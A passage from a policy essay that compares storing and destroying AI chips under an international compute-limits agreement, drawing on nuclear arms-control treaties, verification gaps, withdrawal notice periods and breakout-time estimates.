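People usually reply that this difference is real but the comparison is still useful, because negotiators can learn from nuclear treaties how to count, move, seal and destroy items. The chips' civilian value affects how much a country would pay for each step, and whether it would agree to it at all.

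The objection also weakens the case for storage. The 100,000 chips in the example cost about $3.1 billion. If they stay useful for three or four years, leaving them idle wastes roughly $0.8-1 billion a year. Four years of storage would cost the owners most of what destruction would, while other countries would face a short breakout time throughout.

Owners of idle chips would also have a reason to press for an end to the agreement. A cloud company would lose income every day its chips were off, whereas the US Air Force lost no income when its warheads went into a depot. Governments could compensate the owners, though this would cost more the longer the storage lasted.

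### Critics of arms control for AI

Some critics think arms control is the wrong framework for AI. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument.) They argue that countries compete over computing time, models, skilled engineers and electricity, none of which inspectors can cap. They add that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see.

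This objection is serious for rules about how people use chips but much weaker against storage, because a chip that is switched off can't do either task. Their own proposal also relies on controlling hardware. They want the United States and its allies to deny advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China and other rivals, and they call hardware the most visible input to control.

They are more convincing when they describe how easily people get around such controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men over a scheme that allegedly hid the real destination of servers with restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review that they cite found at least 11 Chinese organisations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services. Storage would prevent cloud access, since nobody can rent a chip that is switched off, but smuggled chips would never reach storage.

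Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. Seals and cameras on declared chips would not prevent this if the Chinese government had hidden other chips before the first count. Even clear evidence of cheating, such as a broken seal, would help only if somebody responded to it. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the wars but lacked the will to act.

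McNamara, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, finds some value in the nuclear comparison but sees limits to it. Governments own and guard nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most AI and sell it across the economy. Once developed, an AI system is also often fairly easy to copy, much easier than a nuclear weapon. But he accepts that governments can track the chips used for training, as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The ease of copying AI systems is a reason to regulate chips, which can't be downloaded.

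Daley is more sympathetic to arms control, but he describes the analogy as "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can borrow arms control's methods for inspecting a rival without learning too many of its secrets, but they can't assume that countries will have the same reasons for restraint. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If the first country to build a much more powerful AI would gain a lasting monopoly, the country in the lead would have little reason to give up its chance at one.

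Russia could accept a larger American reserve of stored warheads provided enough of its own warheads would survive an attack for it to retaliate. A country that fell behind in AI might have no such protection, so it would have more reason to fear that its rival would put stored chips back into service than Russia had to fear the return of stored warheads.

Daley's account of inspections is more encouraging for storage. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides could not agree, partly because inspectors could also spy, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The spying problem is acute when inspectors check what chips compute, because they may learn about a company's methods or a military programme.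 Inspectors who check sealed, idle chips see far less, although a rival could still learn from the inventory how quickly the country could bring its computing capacity back into use.

### Rules that would close the treaty's gaps

A storage agreement could avoid the Moscow Treaty's omissions. Most of the remedies are already in the MIRI draft or in earlier nuclear treaties, though the draft applies them to chips that keep running.

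| Gap in the Moscow Treaty | What it allowed | Chip rule that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed definition | Each side could count warheads in its own way | Count every chip by computing capacity, wherever it is and whether or not it is running, until its certified destruction |
| No interim limits | A country could exceed the limit until the last day | Set dates for storing each share of the chips, and apply the limit on working chips every day from then on |
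| No verification | Neither side could confirm the other's total | Keep a register with serial numbers, seal the store, meter its electricity and make frequent unannounced counts |
| Retained carriers | The United States could put warheads back on missiles it had kept | Store chips away from data centres, and remove the fast networks from empty halls or convert them to other uses |
| Three months' notice of withdrawal, with no reason required | Either side could leave quickly | Require a longer notice period, with the chips sealed and no new halls under construction until it ends |

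The definition is probably the easiest gap to close. The American count of warheads fell whenever the United States moved a bomb from a bomber base to a depot. A chip agreement could avoid this by recording one total for chips in use and another for all chips. Moving a chip into storage would then lower only the first. The United States and Russia never agreed to publish a total that included their stored warheads.

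Interim limits matter more for chips than they did for warheads, because a few months without supervision could be enough to train a model. A fixed end date would also cause trouble. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to speed up. In a storage regime, they might prepare data halls so that the chips could return the day after expiry. A limit that applied for only one day, as the Moscow Treaty's did, would be the worst arrangement for chips.

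Rules about computer halls would be harder to write than rules about missiles. An inspector can recognize a missile silo, but a large hall with a strong power supply may belong to an ordinary cloud company. The agreement could require countries to declare any building that could supply, say, 10 megawatts to computers, and let inspectors look inside. This would cover many buildings without AI chips, so it would cost more and annoy more people than inspecting only the storage sites.

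The right length of notice depends on how quickly stored chips could be put back into use. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a notice period of four months, which is shorter than most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required (28th percentile). The paper assumes that large data centres will take as long to build as they do now, but a country that had kept its empty data centres would not need to build new ones.

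Colossus also took almost exactly four months to build. A country that had given up its halls could announce its withdrawal, build a new hall during the notice period and install its chips soon after the period ended. The rule in the table therefore bans construction as well as the early return of chips. The MIRI draft goes much further. It requires a country to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable the chips before leaving. The country must also decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition found in the older nuclear treaties but not in the Moscow Treaty.

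Even with all five rules, a country with stored chips could break the agreement openly. Everyone would know at once from the seals, but the country's breakout time would still be a few months at most for the runs in the earlier table.

### What destruction adds

If chips are destroyed, a country has to obtain new ones instead of reinstalling the old ones. How much longer this takes depends on production. When NVIDIA described Colossus, xAI was already doubling it to 200,000 chips, so one company was buying as many chips as the example store holds. Without a cap on production, a rich country might replace 100,000 destroyed chips within months. If a cap allowed it 50,000 H100-equivalents a year, replacing them would take two years, compared with 19 days to bring the same number back from storage.

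START's approach of destroying the carriers but not the warheads would work poorly for chips, because data halls are easier to replace than chips. Destroying the halls and keeping the chips would raise the return time from 19 days to 122. Destroying the chips instead could add years, if the agreement also limited chip production.

Destroying the chips would also end the need to guard them. An H100 is expensive and small enough to carry, so a warehouse of them would attract thieves and smugglers for as long as it existed.

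Destroying chips would still not address hidden chips or models that already exist, and it would deprive an honest country of its quickest means of response. Suppose one country secretly keeps 5,000 of its 100,000 chips and a second country keeps none. The hidden chips would need about 3.2 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With 100,000 chips in storage and a hall ready, the second country could finish the same run 77 days after discovering the cheating, so it could discover the cheating almost three years into the secret run and still finish no later than the first country. If it had destroyed its chips and could make only 50,000 a year, it would need about ten months, even if it put each new chip to work at once, and would have to discover the cheating within about 2.4 years.

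Whether this favours storage depends on what a government fears most. A government that mainly fears falling behind would want to keep its chips for the same reason the Bush administration wanted to keep its warheads. Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence no matter who builds it, so they would see a second country racing to catch up as an added danger.

A government could also store chips first and make their destruction a penalty for cheating. The version of the MIRI draft on the website If Anyone Builds It notes that gathering chips in declared places would make it easier for other countries to destroy them if their owner kept violating the agreement. Such an attack on the United States or China would risk war, and it would be unnecessary if both sides had already destroyed their chips under supervision.
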